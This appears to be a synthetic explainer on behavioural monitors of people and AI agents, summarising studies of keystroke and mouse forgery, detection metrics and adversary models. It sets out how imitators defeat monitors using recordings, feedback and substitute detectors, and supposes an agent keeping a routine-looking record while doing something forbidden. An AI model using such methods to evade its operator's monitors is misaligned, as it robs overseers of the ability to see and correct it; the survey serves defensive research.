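# How well behavioral monitors of AI agents hold up against imitation of normal activity

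## What does a behavioral monitor measure, and who might imitate normal behavior?

A behavioral monitor classifies an actor by how it acts, not by a password, a key or a declared identity. The actor may be a person at a keyboard, a simple script or an AI agent. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through a browser or a command line. Companies sell behavioral monitors as a second check after a password and as a way to keep automated programs off websites.

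The idea of identifying people by their behavior is older than computers. In the nineteenth century, a telegraph dispatcher could recognize operators by the rhythm of their keying, as Khan, Devlen and colleagues recount in *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics* (2023). An IBM researcher collected typing data for the same purpose in the 1970s, and research on mouse movements picked up around 2000. But behavior has never been secret, so anyone who can observe it can try to reproduce it. There is a fair amount of evidence on how well monitors withstand such imitation for human typists, and much less for AI agents.

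### What there is to measure

Keystroke dynamics is the timing of typing. Hold time is the time between pressing a key and releasing it. Inter-key time is the time between pressing one key and pressing the next. Some studies also use the time between releasing one key and pressing the next, which is negative when a fast typist presses the second key before releasing the first. Killourhy and Maxion's *Keystroke Dynamics*, the web page for a widely used set of typing data, includes an example row in which a volunteer held the period key for 149.1 milliseconds. The volunteer pressed the next key 397.9 milliseconds after pressing the period, which leaves 248.8 milliseconds between release and press.

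Those timings came from a laptop with an external clock accurate to 0.2 milliseconds, but a website has to rely on the timings the browser reports. In *I can be You*, Tey, Gupta and Gao trained volunteers to copy other people's typing. They note that browser timings on Windows XP machines moved in steps of about 16 milliseconds, which is coarse compared with a hold time of about 100 milliseconds.

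What people type also matters. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fixed text, where the user types the same password at enrollment and at every later check, from free text, where the monitor has to recognize a typist from any words they type. Fixed text is easier to compare because each timing has an exact counterpart in the user's record. Free text suits monitoring that continues after login.

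Mouse dynamics covers the path, speed and timing of pointer movement and clicks. Software logs raw events (a position, a button press, a turn of the wheel, each with its time) and groups them into actions such as a movement, a drag or a point-and-click. Khan and colleagues list the features researchers compute from those actions. The main ones are path length, speed, acceleration, jerk (how fast the acceleration changes), curvature, click timing, and straightness, which is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the pointer traveled. A pointer that travels 500 pixels to reach a button 400 pixels away has a straightness of 0.8.

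Mouse timings depend on the page as well as the person. The time to reach a target grows with its distance and shrinks with its width, a standard result in experimental psychology known as Fitts's law. A small button in a far corner slows everybody down, so a monitor trained on one layout may misclassify the same person on another.

An agent that works through commands may produce no typing or pointer movement. Action monitors instead read the sequence of an agent's commands, tool calls (requests to other software) or network requests. *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in agents, represents an agent's history as an alternating list of actions and the observations they returned.

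### Four tasks that share a name

"Detection" can mean at least four different jobs, and a good result on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Verifying one person is a one-to-one comparison. A user enrolls by typing a password repeatedly, and the monitor compares each new attempt with that record. To pass, an imitator has to resemble that particular user.

A monitor that distinguishes people from programs learns from many of both and classifies each visitor as one or the other, without comparing the visitor to an enrolled user. A program therefore only has to resemble some person rather than a particular one, which may make imitation easier. It may also leave traces that no person leaves, which would make it easier to detect. Results on human imitators can therefore overstate or understate how well a monitor detects programs.

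A website may also want to tell AI agents apart, perhaps to admit one company's agent and charge another's. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) trained a classifier to identify whether a visit came from a human or from one of seven AI browsing agents (language-model systems that operate a web browser to carry out tasks).

A monitor that flags departures from a baseline needs no second group for comparison. It learns what an actor usually does and raises an alarm when behavior differs enough from that. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes TraceAegis as a system of this kind, which learns templates from records of an agent's runs and checks each new run against them. Such a monitor can flag a harmless run that is unusual only because the agent got an unusual assignment, and it misses a harmful run that stays close to the template.

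### How a score becomes a decision

Nearly all these monitors reduce behavior to a number and compare the number with a threshold. One of the simplest methods for typing, and a surprisingly good one, is the scaled Manhattan distance. Tey and colleagues give the formula:

score = |t₁ − m₁| / d₁ + |t₂ − m₂| / d₂ + … + |tₙ − mₙ| / dₙ

Each t is a timing in the new attempt, m is the user's mean for that timing, and d is the user's usual deviation from the mean. This deviation is the sum of the enrollment samples' distances from the mean, divided by the number of samples minus one. If a user held the "c" key for 88, 92, 100, 108 and 112 milliseconds in five samples, the mean is 100, the distances add up to 40, and d is 40 / 4 = 10.

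A sequence of three keys has three hold times and two inter-key times. The table shows two attempts at typing "cat", with invented timings in milliseconds.

| Timing | User's mean | Usual deviation | User's new attempt | Adds | Stranger's attempt | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold "c" | 100 | 10 | 105 | 0.5 | 130 | 3.0 |
| Hold "a" | 90 | 10 | 85 | 0.5 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Hold "t" | 110 | 20 | 120 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
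| "c" to "a" | 200 | 25 | 225 | 1.0 | 150 | 2.0 |
| "a" to "t" | 160 | 20 | 150 | 0.5 | 210 | 2.5 |
| Score | | | | 3.0 | | 9.0 |

The method works as well as it does because it divides each miss by the user's usual deviation for that timing. The stranger misses the hold on "c" by 30 milliseconds and the gap from "a" to "t" by 50, but the miss on "c" adds more to the score because this user's hold on "c" varies very little.

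To interpret a score such as 9.0, someone has to choose a threshold, and the monitor accepts any score below it. Suppose the user types "cat" ten times and scores 2.1, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2, 4.8, 5.5, 6.4 and 8.2, while ten strangers score 4.5, 5.9, 7.1, 7.8, 9.0, 9.6, 10.4, 11.7, 13.0 and 15.2. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of impostor attempts that the monitor accepts, and the false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of legitimate attempts that it rejects.

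| Threshold | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 10% | 30% |
| 6 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 40% | 10% |

A lower threshold rejects more strangers but also more of the user's own attempts. No threshold avoids both errors, because the two sets of scores overlap. At a threshold of 6, both error rates are 20% in this example, and this shared rate is the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a detector in one number without making them decide which error matters more.

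AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a detector ranks a random impostor as more suspicious than a random legitimate user. It does not depend on the threshold. For example, ten attempts by the user and ten by strangers make 100 pairs. If the stranger has the higher suspicion score in 92 of them, the AUC is 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5.

If the strangers imitate the user well enough to halve each of their own scores, the FAR at the old threshold of 6 rises from 20% to 80%. The FRR stays at 20% because the user's scores haven't changed, so a company that relied only on customer complaints wouldn't notice the problem. The AUC falls to about 0.58. Bringing the FAR back to 20% would take a threshold of around 3.2, at which the monitor rejects seven of the user's ten attempts.

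Error rates depend heavily on the test. Killourhy and Maxion had 51 volunteers type the same ten-character password 400 times each, over eight sessions. They built each user's record from that person's first 200 repetitions, then tested it on the person's last 200 and on the first five repetitions by each of the other 50 volunteers. The best of 14 detectors, the scaled Manhattan distance, had an average EER of 9.62%. The standard deviation across users was 6.9 percentage points, so some people were much easier to protect than others. The design probably makes the detectors look slightly better than they are, because it compares a practiced user with strangers typing the password for the first time.

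Chang and colleagues list later neural networks with EERs of 2.3% and 3% on the same data. Killourhy and Maxion warn against using such figures to rank detectors when the test procedures differ. Their warning looks justified. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 85 people type 40 different passwords every week for eight weeks. Their scaled Manhattan detector had an EER of 21.0% even when enrollment and test fell in the same week, more than double the benchmark figure for the same basic method. They attribute the gap to differences in test design but could not determine which difference mattered most.

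Their results also show that a detector's EER can be a poor guide to its performance at strict thresholds. When they set the thresholds to hold the FAR at 1%, the scaled Manhattan detector rejected 91.5% of legitimate attempts, and the best of the four detectors still rejected 79.7%. The detector with the lowest EER did not perform best at this setting.

### Adversaries, ordered by what they know

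All the measured rates so far are for zero-effort impostors, who make no attempt to imitate the behavior being checked. Usually there is no actual attacker, and researchers score recordings of other users against the target's record. *GANTouch* (2022), a study of touchscreen authentication, treats this test as the baseline and attributes its popularity mainly to convenience. An AI agent that fills in a form without trying to look human is much like a zero-effort impostor.

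The next level up is informed imitators, who have data on normal behavior and try to reproduce it. The less informed ones know population statistics on how people type or move a mouse, but nothing about the target. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg, 2020) cites an attack on keystroke authentication that used a database of typing. Such statistics should help more against a monitor that separates people from programs than against one that verifies a single typist.

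An imitator who has samples of the target's own behavior is more likely to succeed. The samples might come from a leaked database of enrollment records. Such a leak is harder to recover from than a password leak, because users can change their passwords but can hardly change how they type.

The adaptive imitator also gets feedback from the detector, either a score or just an acceptance or refusal, and adjusts to it. Website visitors always get some feedback like this, since they can tell when the site has blocked them. A company that used a monitor's verdicts to train its own agent would give the agent the same information, even if no one intended to.

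Adversaries differ in capability and effort as well as knowledge. Mayrhofer and colleagues grade capability from an ordinary user up to the manufacturer of the device and, separately, effort from the resources of one individual up to those of a state. Somebody with modest knowledge and a great deal of computing power may do more damage than a ranking by knowledge suggests. Still, that ranking is the most useful one for reading the experiments, because it shows what kind of adversary a low error rate was measured against. Mayrhofer and colleagues found in their survey that most work on biometric login for mobile devices tested only zero-effort attacks, and they argue that such weak assumptions make the methods look safer than they are.

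### Frozen and retrained detectors

What the detector has learned matters as much as what the imitator knows. Researchers test a "frozen" detector as released, without retraining it on the imitation it faces. If an imitation gets past it, this shows that the monitor now in use would fail, but the imitation may still differ from real activity in ways the detector was never trained to detect.

To test whether a detector could learn to tell imitation from normal activity, researchers retrain it on labeled examples of the imitation and then test it on new ones. Success shows that a usable difference exists, but not that anyone would have caught the first attack, because a defender in the field may have no labeled examples until well after the damage. *NeuroIDBench* (2024), a benchmark for brainwave authentication, similarly distinguishes known attackers, whose data the detector has learned from,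 from unknown ones, which it describes as more realistic and harder to stop.

Results on the two tests can differ widely. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network only on sessions from people and scripted bots, and it classified 34.5% of AI agent sessions as human. When they added agent sessions to the training data as a third category, the same type of network made no mistakes about agents. The agents were new to the first network but were not imitating anyone.

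A frozen detector can become less accurate even without an adversary, because people's behavior changes over time. In the study by Parkinson and colleagues, the scaled Manhattan detector's equal error rate rose from 21.0% to 33.1% when seven weeks separated enrollment from the test. So when a frozen detector does badly against an imitator some months after its release, this drift may explain part of the failure.

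### Two settings

What a monitor can measure, and who has a reason to imitate normal behavior, depend on who runs the monitor. The first setting is a website watching visitors it does not control. More than half of the traffic to sites on the network company Cloudflare is now automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). Much of that traffic is welcome. An agent may be booking a flight for a paying customer, for example, but the site often cannot tell whom it is acting for. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) points out that servers see only the intermediary, not the user behind it. Agents can declare themselves, and some sign their requests cryptographically, but Wang and colleagues stress that this is voluntary and that a malicious operator can decline. The site then has only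 the agent's behavior on its own pages to judge by. The likely imitators are people who want their programs to pass as customers, for instance to scrape pages or try out stolen passwords.

The second setting is an operator watching its own agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level. Such an operator knows which agents it is running, can record their commands and tool calls, and can stop or restrict them. It has little use for typing rhythm. The imitator here would be an agent whose record of work looks routine while it does something forbidden, either because an outsider has taken control of it or because the model is pursuing something its operator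 did not ask for.

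## How often do keystroke monitors accept forged typing?

Researchers have measured forgery of typing for longer than forgery of any other behavior. One monitor accepted 1.5% of forged attempts, and another accepted 99%. Much of the gap comes from what the imitator knew about the target, and some of it from whether the monitor had already been trained to recognize the forgeries.

The imitators in these experiments were purpose-built programs or people, not AI agents. Most of the monitors verified one enrolled user.

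### Imitators with only other people's typing

Stefan, Shu and Yao (2012), in *Robustness of keystroke-dynamics based biometrics against synthetic forgeries*, tested whether a program could pass as a particular person without any data on that person. Twenty people, mostly college students, typed five strings (web addresses, email addresses and a password) 35 times each. For each person and string, a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups of examples, learned to distinguish that person's typing from the others'. The classifiers accepted 4.2% of attempts by other people, who were not trying to imitate anyone.

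Two programs then forged the typing of 10 of these people on three of the strings, using data from the 19 other participants and none from the target. The classifier accepted only 1.5% of the forgeries. People who made no effort to imitate the target were accepted more often, about 3.4% of the time for the same three strings and a mixed group of men and women. The 4.2% figure is less comparable because it also averages in separate comparisons among men and among women.

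That is an odd result for a forgery, and the training probably explains it. In each test, Stefan and colleagues trained the classifier on the target's typing and on forgeries from the same program used in the test. We therefore can't infer from the 1.5% how many forgeries would have passed a monitor trained only on human typing. They also tuned the classifier by hand for every user and every string, which would be impractical for a company with thousands of customers.

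The result also assumes, as they state, that nobody has recorded the target's own keystrokes. They left better forgeries to future work and doubted that criminals would bother with them, since breaking into another computer would be easier. Other researchers had produced better forgeries by 2013.

In *Examining a Large Keystroke Biometrics Dataset for Statistical-Attack Openings*, Serwadda and Phoha (2013) analyzed two years of typing by more than 3,000 users and designed forgeries to resemble the typical user. Against three password verifiers, the forgeries raised the mean equal error rate (EER) by between 28.6% and 84.4%. These are relative increases, so a verifier that started at 10% would end up between 12.9% and 18.4%. It would be noticeably weaker but would still stop most forgeries.

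The loss of protection varied a good deal around these averages. It was greater for shorter strings, and much greater for some users than for others. For a company with many customers, the least protected users may matter more than the average.

Sun and Upadhyaya (2018), in *Synthetic forgery attack against continuous keystroke authentication systems*, tested not passwords but monitors that keep checking a user after login. They too forged typing from other users' data, and the monitors became worse at recognizing people. They call these results initial, so I would treat them as evidence that forgery weakens these monitors, but only weak evidence of how much.

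Typing on a phone also moves it, so a monitor can measure that motion as well as the keystrokes. In *On the Effectiveness of Sensor-enhanced Keystroke Dynamics Against Statistical Attacks*, Stanciu, Spolaor and colleagues (2016) had 20 students type two passwords repeatedly on the same model of phone while its motion sensors ran. They compared 16 detectors, each of which measures how much a new attempt differs from the user's earlier ones. The forger had statistics on the other students but no data from the target.

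With typing rhythm alone, the detectors' EERs rose from 8.5–10.2% against zero-effort impostors to 31.5–50.6% under forgery, where guessing would give 50%. These are worst cases, because Stanciu and colleagues report the forger's most successful run against each detector, but they are far worse than anything Serwadda and Phoha found.

Motion sensors made some detectors much harder to deceive. Forgery raised the EER of the best detector that combined typing rhythm and motion from 0.09% to 0.22%, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim that forgery raised the EER by less than 0.14 percentage points. That claim does not hold for every detector, since the EER of another one using the same data rose from 0.46% to 14.92%. When that detector used motion data alone, forgery raised its EER only to 3.9%. Adding typing rhythm had made it easier to deceive, presumably because a good match on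 rhythm made up for a poor match on motion.

Sensors protected users in the experiment because other people's motion data were a poor guide to the users' own. The forger did not have to move a real phone and could submit any sensor readings at all. A forger with recordings of the target's motion might do much better, but Stanciu and colleagues excluded this case. They consider a system already compromised once an attacker can record the victim.

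### Imitators with a recording of the target

A short recording of a user's typing can greatly improve a forgery's chances of being accepted. For *Making Impostor Pass Rates Meaningless*, Rahman, Balagani and Phoha (2011) collected 1,300 to 2,900 keystrokes of free text from each of 50 users over three periods. Two verifiers had equal error rates of 10% to 15% on this typing without any imitation. The researchers then made 10,000 forged attempts per user, based on 50 to 200 recorded keystrokes, which is less than two lines of a typical email. Among verifier settings that accepted fewer than 11% of impostors who made no attempt to imitate the user, the highest acceptance rate for forgeries was 87.75%.

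The 2011 forgeries targeted particular verifiers. In a dissertation covering that work and its sequel, Rahman (2013) explains that the later forgeries were not specific to any verifier, so the imitator needed to know less about the defense. The sequel, *Snoop-Forge-Replay Attacks on Continuous Verification With Keystrokes* (Rahman, Balagani and Phoha, 2013), reports 2,640 experiments on four verification methods. All four were vulnerable, and 20 to 100 recorded keystrokes were enough for the forgeries to work.

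Stanciu and colleagues report EERs of 43.0% to 96.5% for those later experiments. An EER above 50% means the verifier accepts forgeries more often than the user's own typing. At 96.5%, it accepts 96.5% of the forgeries and rejects 96.5% of the user's own attempts. The forgeries match the stored record more closely than the user's real typing does, possibly because people's typing varies from session to session and a forgery need not vary in the same way. A match that is too close could itself reveal a forgery, and some detectors look for forged typing directly.

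If malware is already on a customer's computer, the attacker has simpler ways to do harm than copying the customer's typing rhythm. This is a fair reason to set aside imitators who have a recording of the customer's typing, as both Stefan's and Stanciu's groups did, but it assumes that recording someone's typing requires breaking into their machine.

Two pieces of work on screen recordings seem to weaken that assumption. *Spoofing keystroke dynamics authentication through synthetic typing pattern extracted from screen-recorded video* (2022) describes an experiment with 14 participants, including students, lecturers and software engineers, that used only video of their screens as they typed. *E-Meet (or Emit?) My Keystrokes*, a conference talk about recordings of screen-sharing meetings, reports a 67% chance of deceiving a keystroke verifier. I would treat that figure as rough, because the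 chance depends heavily on the verifier and its threshold. The use of screen recordings matters more than the figure, because people often share their screens with strangers without thinking of it as handing over a biometric.

*Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about typing on phones. A person's typing rhythm is hard to imitate just by watching them type, but easy to copy from a recording unless the monitor also checks something else.

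### People who practice with feedback

A program can produce any keystroke timings, but a person has to train their fingers to imitate someone else's, and early evidence suggested that this was hard. In a 2007 master's thesis with 21 participants, feedback brought people's typing only 9.7% closer to the target's, and the author took this as a sign that keystroke checks might be very secure.

Tey and colleagues tried again with 84 people and better feedback. Each participant first typed an eight-character password 200 times without knowing whose typing they would later copy. A week later they practiced imitating one of ten randomly chosen targets for at least 30 minutes. They knew the target's average timings but not how much each timing usually varied, and after each try they saw how close they had come. The monitor was the scaled Manhattan detector.

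Before practice, the monitor accepted 24% of attempts at an easy password and 20% at a harder one. The rates usually quoted for after practice, 63% and 42%, come from each person's best 20 consecutive tries. Over all tries in the practice session, the rates were 47% and 29%, and the rise from 20% to 29% for the harder password was not statistically significant.

The true effect of practice probably lies between the full-session figures and those from the best 20 tries in a row. Tey and colleagues reasonably argue that the full session understates what people learned, because it includes their early fumbling and, for some, their boredom. But the "before" figures use every try, and picking the best 20 in a row would have raised those too, even with no learning at all. After practice, 56 people improved, 12 stayed the same and 16 got worse.

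The researchers then invited back 14 people who had shown interest and aptitude. In a second session with the same partial information, their best-20 acceptance rate rose from 77% to 84%, an increase that could have been due to chance. In a final session, they also learned how much each of the target's timings varied, and the feedback now used the detector's own scoring formula. They could earn a bonus and take up to two hours, and their acceptance rate reached 99%.

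This is the most alarming number in the keystroke literature, but it comes from selected people working under ideal conditions. It is good evidence that some people can copy another person's typing well enough to defeat this detector, but a poor estimate of what an average attacker would manage. The final session also changed knowledge, feedback, pay and time all at once, so we can't say how much of the last rise came from knowing more about the target.

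A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. For one target, the original threshold gave an equal error rate (EER) of 20%, meaning that the monitor accepted 20% of impostor attempts and rejected 20% of the target's own. Two trained imitators then passed every time. When Tey and colleagues moved the threshold to balance the errors again, the EER was 70%, so the monitor still accepted most of the forgeries while rejecting most of the target's real typing.

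Neither the imitator's consistency nor the difference in typing speed between imitator and target was visibly related to the imitator's success, with correlations between -0.12 and 0.11. However, easier passwords were easier to imitate. This is a problem for using typing rhythm to make up for weak passwords, since a password that is easy to guess is often easy to type.

Without any practice, one person among the 84 random pairings typed so much like their target that the monitor accepted them more than 80% of the time. Some coincidences like this are likely when a monitor protects many accounts.

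### Why the results differ so much

The table sets the experiments side by side. Rates are for the conditions described above, and "best 20" means the best 20 consecutive tries.

| Study | What the imitator had | People imitated or imitating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stefan and colleagues | Other people's typing | 10 targets | FAR 3.4% | FAR 1.5%, detector trained on the forgeries |
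| Serwadda and Phoha | Population statistics | Data from over 3,000 users | Starting EER | 28.6% to 84.4% above the starting EER |
| Stanciu and colleagues, rhythm only | Population statistics | 20 targets | EER 8.5% to 10.2% | EER 31.5% to 50.6% |
| Stanciu and colleagues, rhythm and motion | Population statistics | 20 targets | EER 0.08% to 0.89% | EER 0.22% to 14.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2011 | 50 to 200 of the target's keystrokes | 50 targets | FAR under 11% | FAR up to 87.75% |
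| Tey and colleagues, easy password | Target's average timings, feedback | 37 imitators | FAR 24% | FAR 47%; best 20, 63% |
| Tey and colleagues, harder password | Target's average timings, feedback | 47 imitators | FAR 20% | FAR 29%; best 20, 42% |
| Tey and colleagues, selected group | Full detector record, feedback | 14 imitators | Best 20, 84% with partial information | Best 20, 99% |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of measure. An EER after forgery applies if the company has noticed the attack and moved its threshold to make the two error rates equal again, while a FAR at the old threshold applies if it has not. In the "cat" example, the imitation that raised the FAR to 80% at the old threshold would give an EER of only 40%. Equally good forgeries can therefore look less effective in the rows that report an EER than in those that report a FAR.

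Knowledge of the target still seems to be the largest factor, but the error rates for different levels of knowledge overlap. Forgeries based only on population statistics raised the EER of Stanciu's rhythm-only detectors to as much as 50.6%, comparable to some results from the 2013 experiments that used the target's own keystrokes. No experiment varied how much the same imitator knew while holding everything else fixed. I am fairly confident that knowing more about the target helps an imitator, but much less confident about how much it helps.

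The two experiments with population statistics produced different results even though their imitators had similar information. Stanciu and colleagues attribute this to how each group selected its forgeries, how many it tested per user (about 350 against 50), and the use of phones instead of ordinary keyboards. They did not test these explanations separately.

An imitator can succeed with little data on the target. Tey and colleagues simulated an imitator who has only ten samples of someone's password typing. The estimated average for a timing fell within 10% of the true value 74% of the time, but the estimated usual deviation came close to the true value only 21% of the time. The deviation determines how heavily the scaled Manhattan detector counts each miss, so an imitator with few samples knows roughly what to aim for but not where accuracy matters most. Even so, the selected group reached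 84% with that kind of knowledge.

No study shows whether free text protects better than a fixed password, because none varied the type of text independently of whose keystrokes the imitator had. With a password, the imitator knows in advance which timings the monitor will check, and an eight-character password has only 15. Free text contains many more combinations of letters, most of which a short recording will miss. Yet the highest acceptance rate for a program in the table comes from free text, probably because Rahman's imitator had the target's own keystrokes, while the programs that attacked passwords had only other people's.

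The length of the text may protect better than its type. Serwadda and Phoha found shorter strings more vulnerable to forgery, and in the experiment by Stefan and colleagues, the monitor accepted fewer ordinary impostors on the two email addresses than on the password. A longer string gives a monitor more chances to detect a difference, but the customer has to type more.

Extra sensors gave the strongest protection, at least against a forger without the target's data, but they require a handheld device. A website that serves desktop browsers cannot rely on motion readings, and it cannot treat their absence as suspicious when most of its human visitors also lack them.

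### Have neural networks changed the picture?

Most of these experiments date from before 2017 and used simple detectors. Neural networks have since reached much lower error rates, but those tests used zero-effort impostors, who don't try to imitate the victim's typing. The networks may not do as well against forgery.

Among the rhythm-only versions of Stanciu's 16 detectors, the one with the lowest equal error rate (EER) against ordinary impostors, 8.46%, rose to 44.96% under forgery. The one with the highest, 10.15%, was the least affected, at 31.47%. A company that chose its detector by the usual benchmark, EER against ordinary impostors, would therefore have chosen one that handled forgery poorly. The detectors' starting EERs differed little and there were only 20 users, so the reversal may be partly luck.

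Forgery tests of neural identity verifiers seem to be rare. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Network for keystroke presentation attack* (Eizaguirre-Peral, Segurola-Gil and Zola, 2022) tested forged typing against TypeNet, a neural network that judges whether two stretches of typing came from the same person. The imitator had access to the target's own typing. When 20 forged sequences were paired with 20 real ones from the target, TypeNet attributed both sequences to the same person in about 95% of comparisons. It also correctly separated the forgeries from other users' typing in 95.5% to 97.5% of comparisons, so it was not accepting every pair.

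The experiment had only one target, and Eizaguirre-Peral and colleagues trained their copy of TypeNet on just 25 of the 168,000 people in the collection they used. A network trained on far more typists might do better. Still, the result shows that a neural verifier can fail in the same way as the older ones when the imitator has data on the target.

More recent work has mostly shifted to distinguishing people from programs, where a detector's performance depends heavily on its training data. In *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, Condrey (2026) reports that five classifiers that perfectly separated people from crude automated typing accepted at least 99.8% of forged sessions as human. None had been trained on such forgeries.

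In *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026) tested detectors that had been given examples of forged typing. They paired 18,816 sessions of human typing with forged sessions of the same text, so that only the timing differed. They made the forgeries in a dozen ways, from crude randomization to neural networks trained on human typing. The detectors ranged from simple classifiers to neural networks.

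The detectors were close to perfect when trained and tested on the same kind of forgery. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, had an AUC above 0.9 for every kind of forgery after 70 keystrokes. It often did much worse on kinds it had not been trained on. This fits the early result by Stefan and colleagues, whose monitor also looked strong against programs it had been trained on.

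Training on a mixture of forgeries helped more with some kinds than others. With the broadest mixture Lotto and colleagues tried, the random forest had an AUC above 0.9 for all but three kinds of forgery. Its AUC was 0.89 for one of those and only about 0.71 for the other two. The mixture included two of these three kinds, but in smaller shares. Adding more variety sometimes made the detector worse at detecting forgeries it had previously caught.

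More elaborate forgeries were not reliably harder to catch. Detectors trained on some of the simpler kinds also recognized forgeries by neural networks, with AUCs above 0.9, but training on the neural forgeries did not prepare a detector for the simpler ones. Lotto and colleagues conclude that covering different kinds of forgery matters more than the detector's complexity. Their results support the importance of coverage well. It is less certain that coverage matters more than complexity, because they report tests on unseen forgeries only for the random forest, and a neural detector might generalize better or worse.

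Detection accuracy also depends on how much is typed. It rose steeply up to about 70 keystrokes and then mostly leveled off. A username and password together usually take fewer keystrokes than that, so a login page may have to decide when the detector is least accurate. All the tests were run offline on computed timings. Lotto and colleagues did not send the forgeries through a real device, where hardware and operating system delays could either expose a forgery or make it harder to detect.

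## Are mouse and touch monitors harder to deceive?

Mouse and touch monitors are probably not much harder to deceive than keystroke monitors. In *Adversarial attacks against mouse- and keyboard-based biometric authentication*, López, Solano and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of forgery against both mouse and keystroke monitors. It passed the mouse monitors up to 87% of the time and the keystroke monitors up to 86%. Pointer movement gives a monitor more to measure than typing does, but it is also harder to compare from one occasion to the next.

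### What pointer movement adds and what it lacks

An eight-character password gives a keystroke monitor only 15 timings. A mouse reports its position many times during a single movement, so a monitor can check the whole path and how the speed changes. People reaching for a button usually cover most of the distance quickly, then slow down and make small corrections near the target.

Measuring speed helps a mouse monitor tell users apart. Li, Devlen and Hou (2026), in *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, turned stretches of 125 mouse positions into images and trained image-recognition networks to distinguish between users. For people playing a stock-trading game, the shape of the path alone gave an equal error rate (EER) of 20.5%, and adding speed reduced it to 12.0%. The impostors were simply other users, so these figures don't measure how well the method detects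 imitation.

A mouse monitor has no equivalent of a fixed text, because two mouse movements rarely start in the same place and end at the same button. Fitts's law could in principle correct for the distance and size of the target, but the mouse-dynamics survey by Khan and colleagues found one study that had confirmed the law on this kind of data and none that had used it to recognize users. A monitor can instead collect more movement before deciding. Li and colleagues found single stretches of 125 positions too unreliable for practical use, so they averaged the scores of several.

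Equipment also affects accuracy. A trackpad user has to lift and reposition a finger during a long movement, which a mouse user rarely needs to do. According to the survey, Jorgensen and Yu rebuilt two published mouse monitors, and the error rates of both rose when users enrolled on one device and were tested on another. One monitor's originally published error rates were about 2.5%, but the rebuilt version, with 17 users, accepted 30.3% of impostors and rejected 37.1% of legitimate attempts.

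Some of the best results may come from recognizing the computer as well as the person. Li and colleagues report their lowest EER, 0.59%, for 21 people who used their own machines. For 28 people who all used the same mouse and display, the lowest was 6.16%. Adding the screen position of each movement to plain path images cut the EER from 9.9% to 0.8% in the first group, but only from 17.8% to 14.4% in the second. The groups differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the network does partly recognize the computer, much of its advantage would disappear against an imitator using the victim's own machine.

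Mouse and touch behavior depends on the page and device, which can also help the defender because a recording made on one may not fit another. *How effective is mouse dynamics against web bots* reports that a detector caught most mouse recordings from one website when a program replayed them on a second site with tasks of different complexity. It also caught every computer-generated path, though a detector trained on labeled examples may do worse on kinds of forgery missing from its training data, as happened with typing. In a study of 25 people, Gong, Payer and colleagues (2015) found that touch behavior changes with the screen's settings, so touch data copied under one setting tend to fail under another.

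### Imitators with recordings of the user's mouse

Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019) ran the most detailed mouse experiment, reported in *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics*. They assumed that the imitator had taken over the user's computer and recorded the user's mouse movements, while the monitor ran on a remote server. The imitator could not inspect the monitor, test movements on it or learn its decisions. The recordings did not overlap with the monitor's training data.

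Tan and colleagues used two public collections of mouse data, one from 10 people doing everyday office work and the other from 23 people playing the stock-trading game. On each, they tested a support vector machine that used 64 hand-designed measurements and a neural network that learned directly from sequences of velocities. Against ordinary impostors, the support vector machine had an EER of 23.1% on the office data and 24.1% on the game data, while the neural network had 12.5% and 29.2%. The best monitors of the time reached EERs of 10% and 13% on the same collections.

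The imitator tried three approaches. The simplest used only summary statistics of the target's movements, and the second trained a neural network to imitate the target. In the third, the imitator trained a substitute for the monitor and designed forgeries that the substitute would accept. The table shows the share of forgeries that the real monitor accepted, with a range where Tan and colleagues tried several versions. The last row shows the share of the real user's own movements that the monitor accepted, calculated from the alert rates they report.

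| What the monitor judged | Office work, support vector machine | Office work, neural network | Trading game, support vector machine | Trading game, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgeries from the target's statistics | 62% | 32% | 39% | 26% |
| Forgeries by a network imitating the target | 38–54% | 55–69% | 38–39% | 39–41% |
| Forgeries shaped to a substitute of a different design | 69–70% | 34–41% | 34–35% | 36–43% |
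| Forgeries shaped to a substitute of the same design | 92% | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| The real user's movements | 59% | 70% | 70% | 52% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that imitating the user usually works better than attacking a substitute monitor, unless the attacker has guessed the real monitor's design. The evidence for that exception is strong, but the evidence for the general claim is weak. Imitation did clearly better against the neural network on the office data and slightly better against the support vector machine on the game data. Attacking a substitute did better against the support vector machine on the office data and produced the single best result. The two methods were about even against the neural network on the game data.

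In the test behind the high figures in the fourth row, the imitator had two advantages. It guessed the design correctly, and it had data on the same group of users that the monitor had learned from. In the ordinary substitute test, the examples of other people came from the other collection. The experiment does not show how much each advantage contributed to the jump to 92%.

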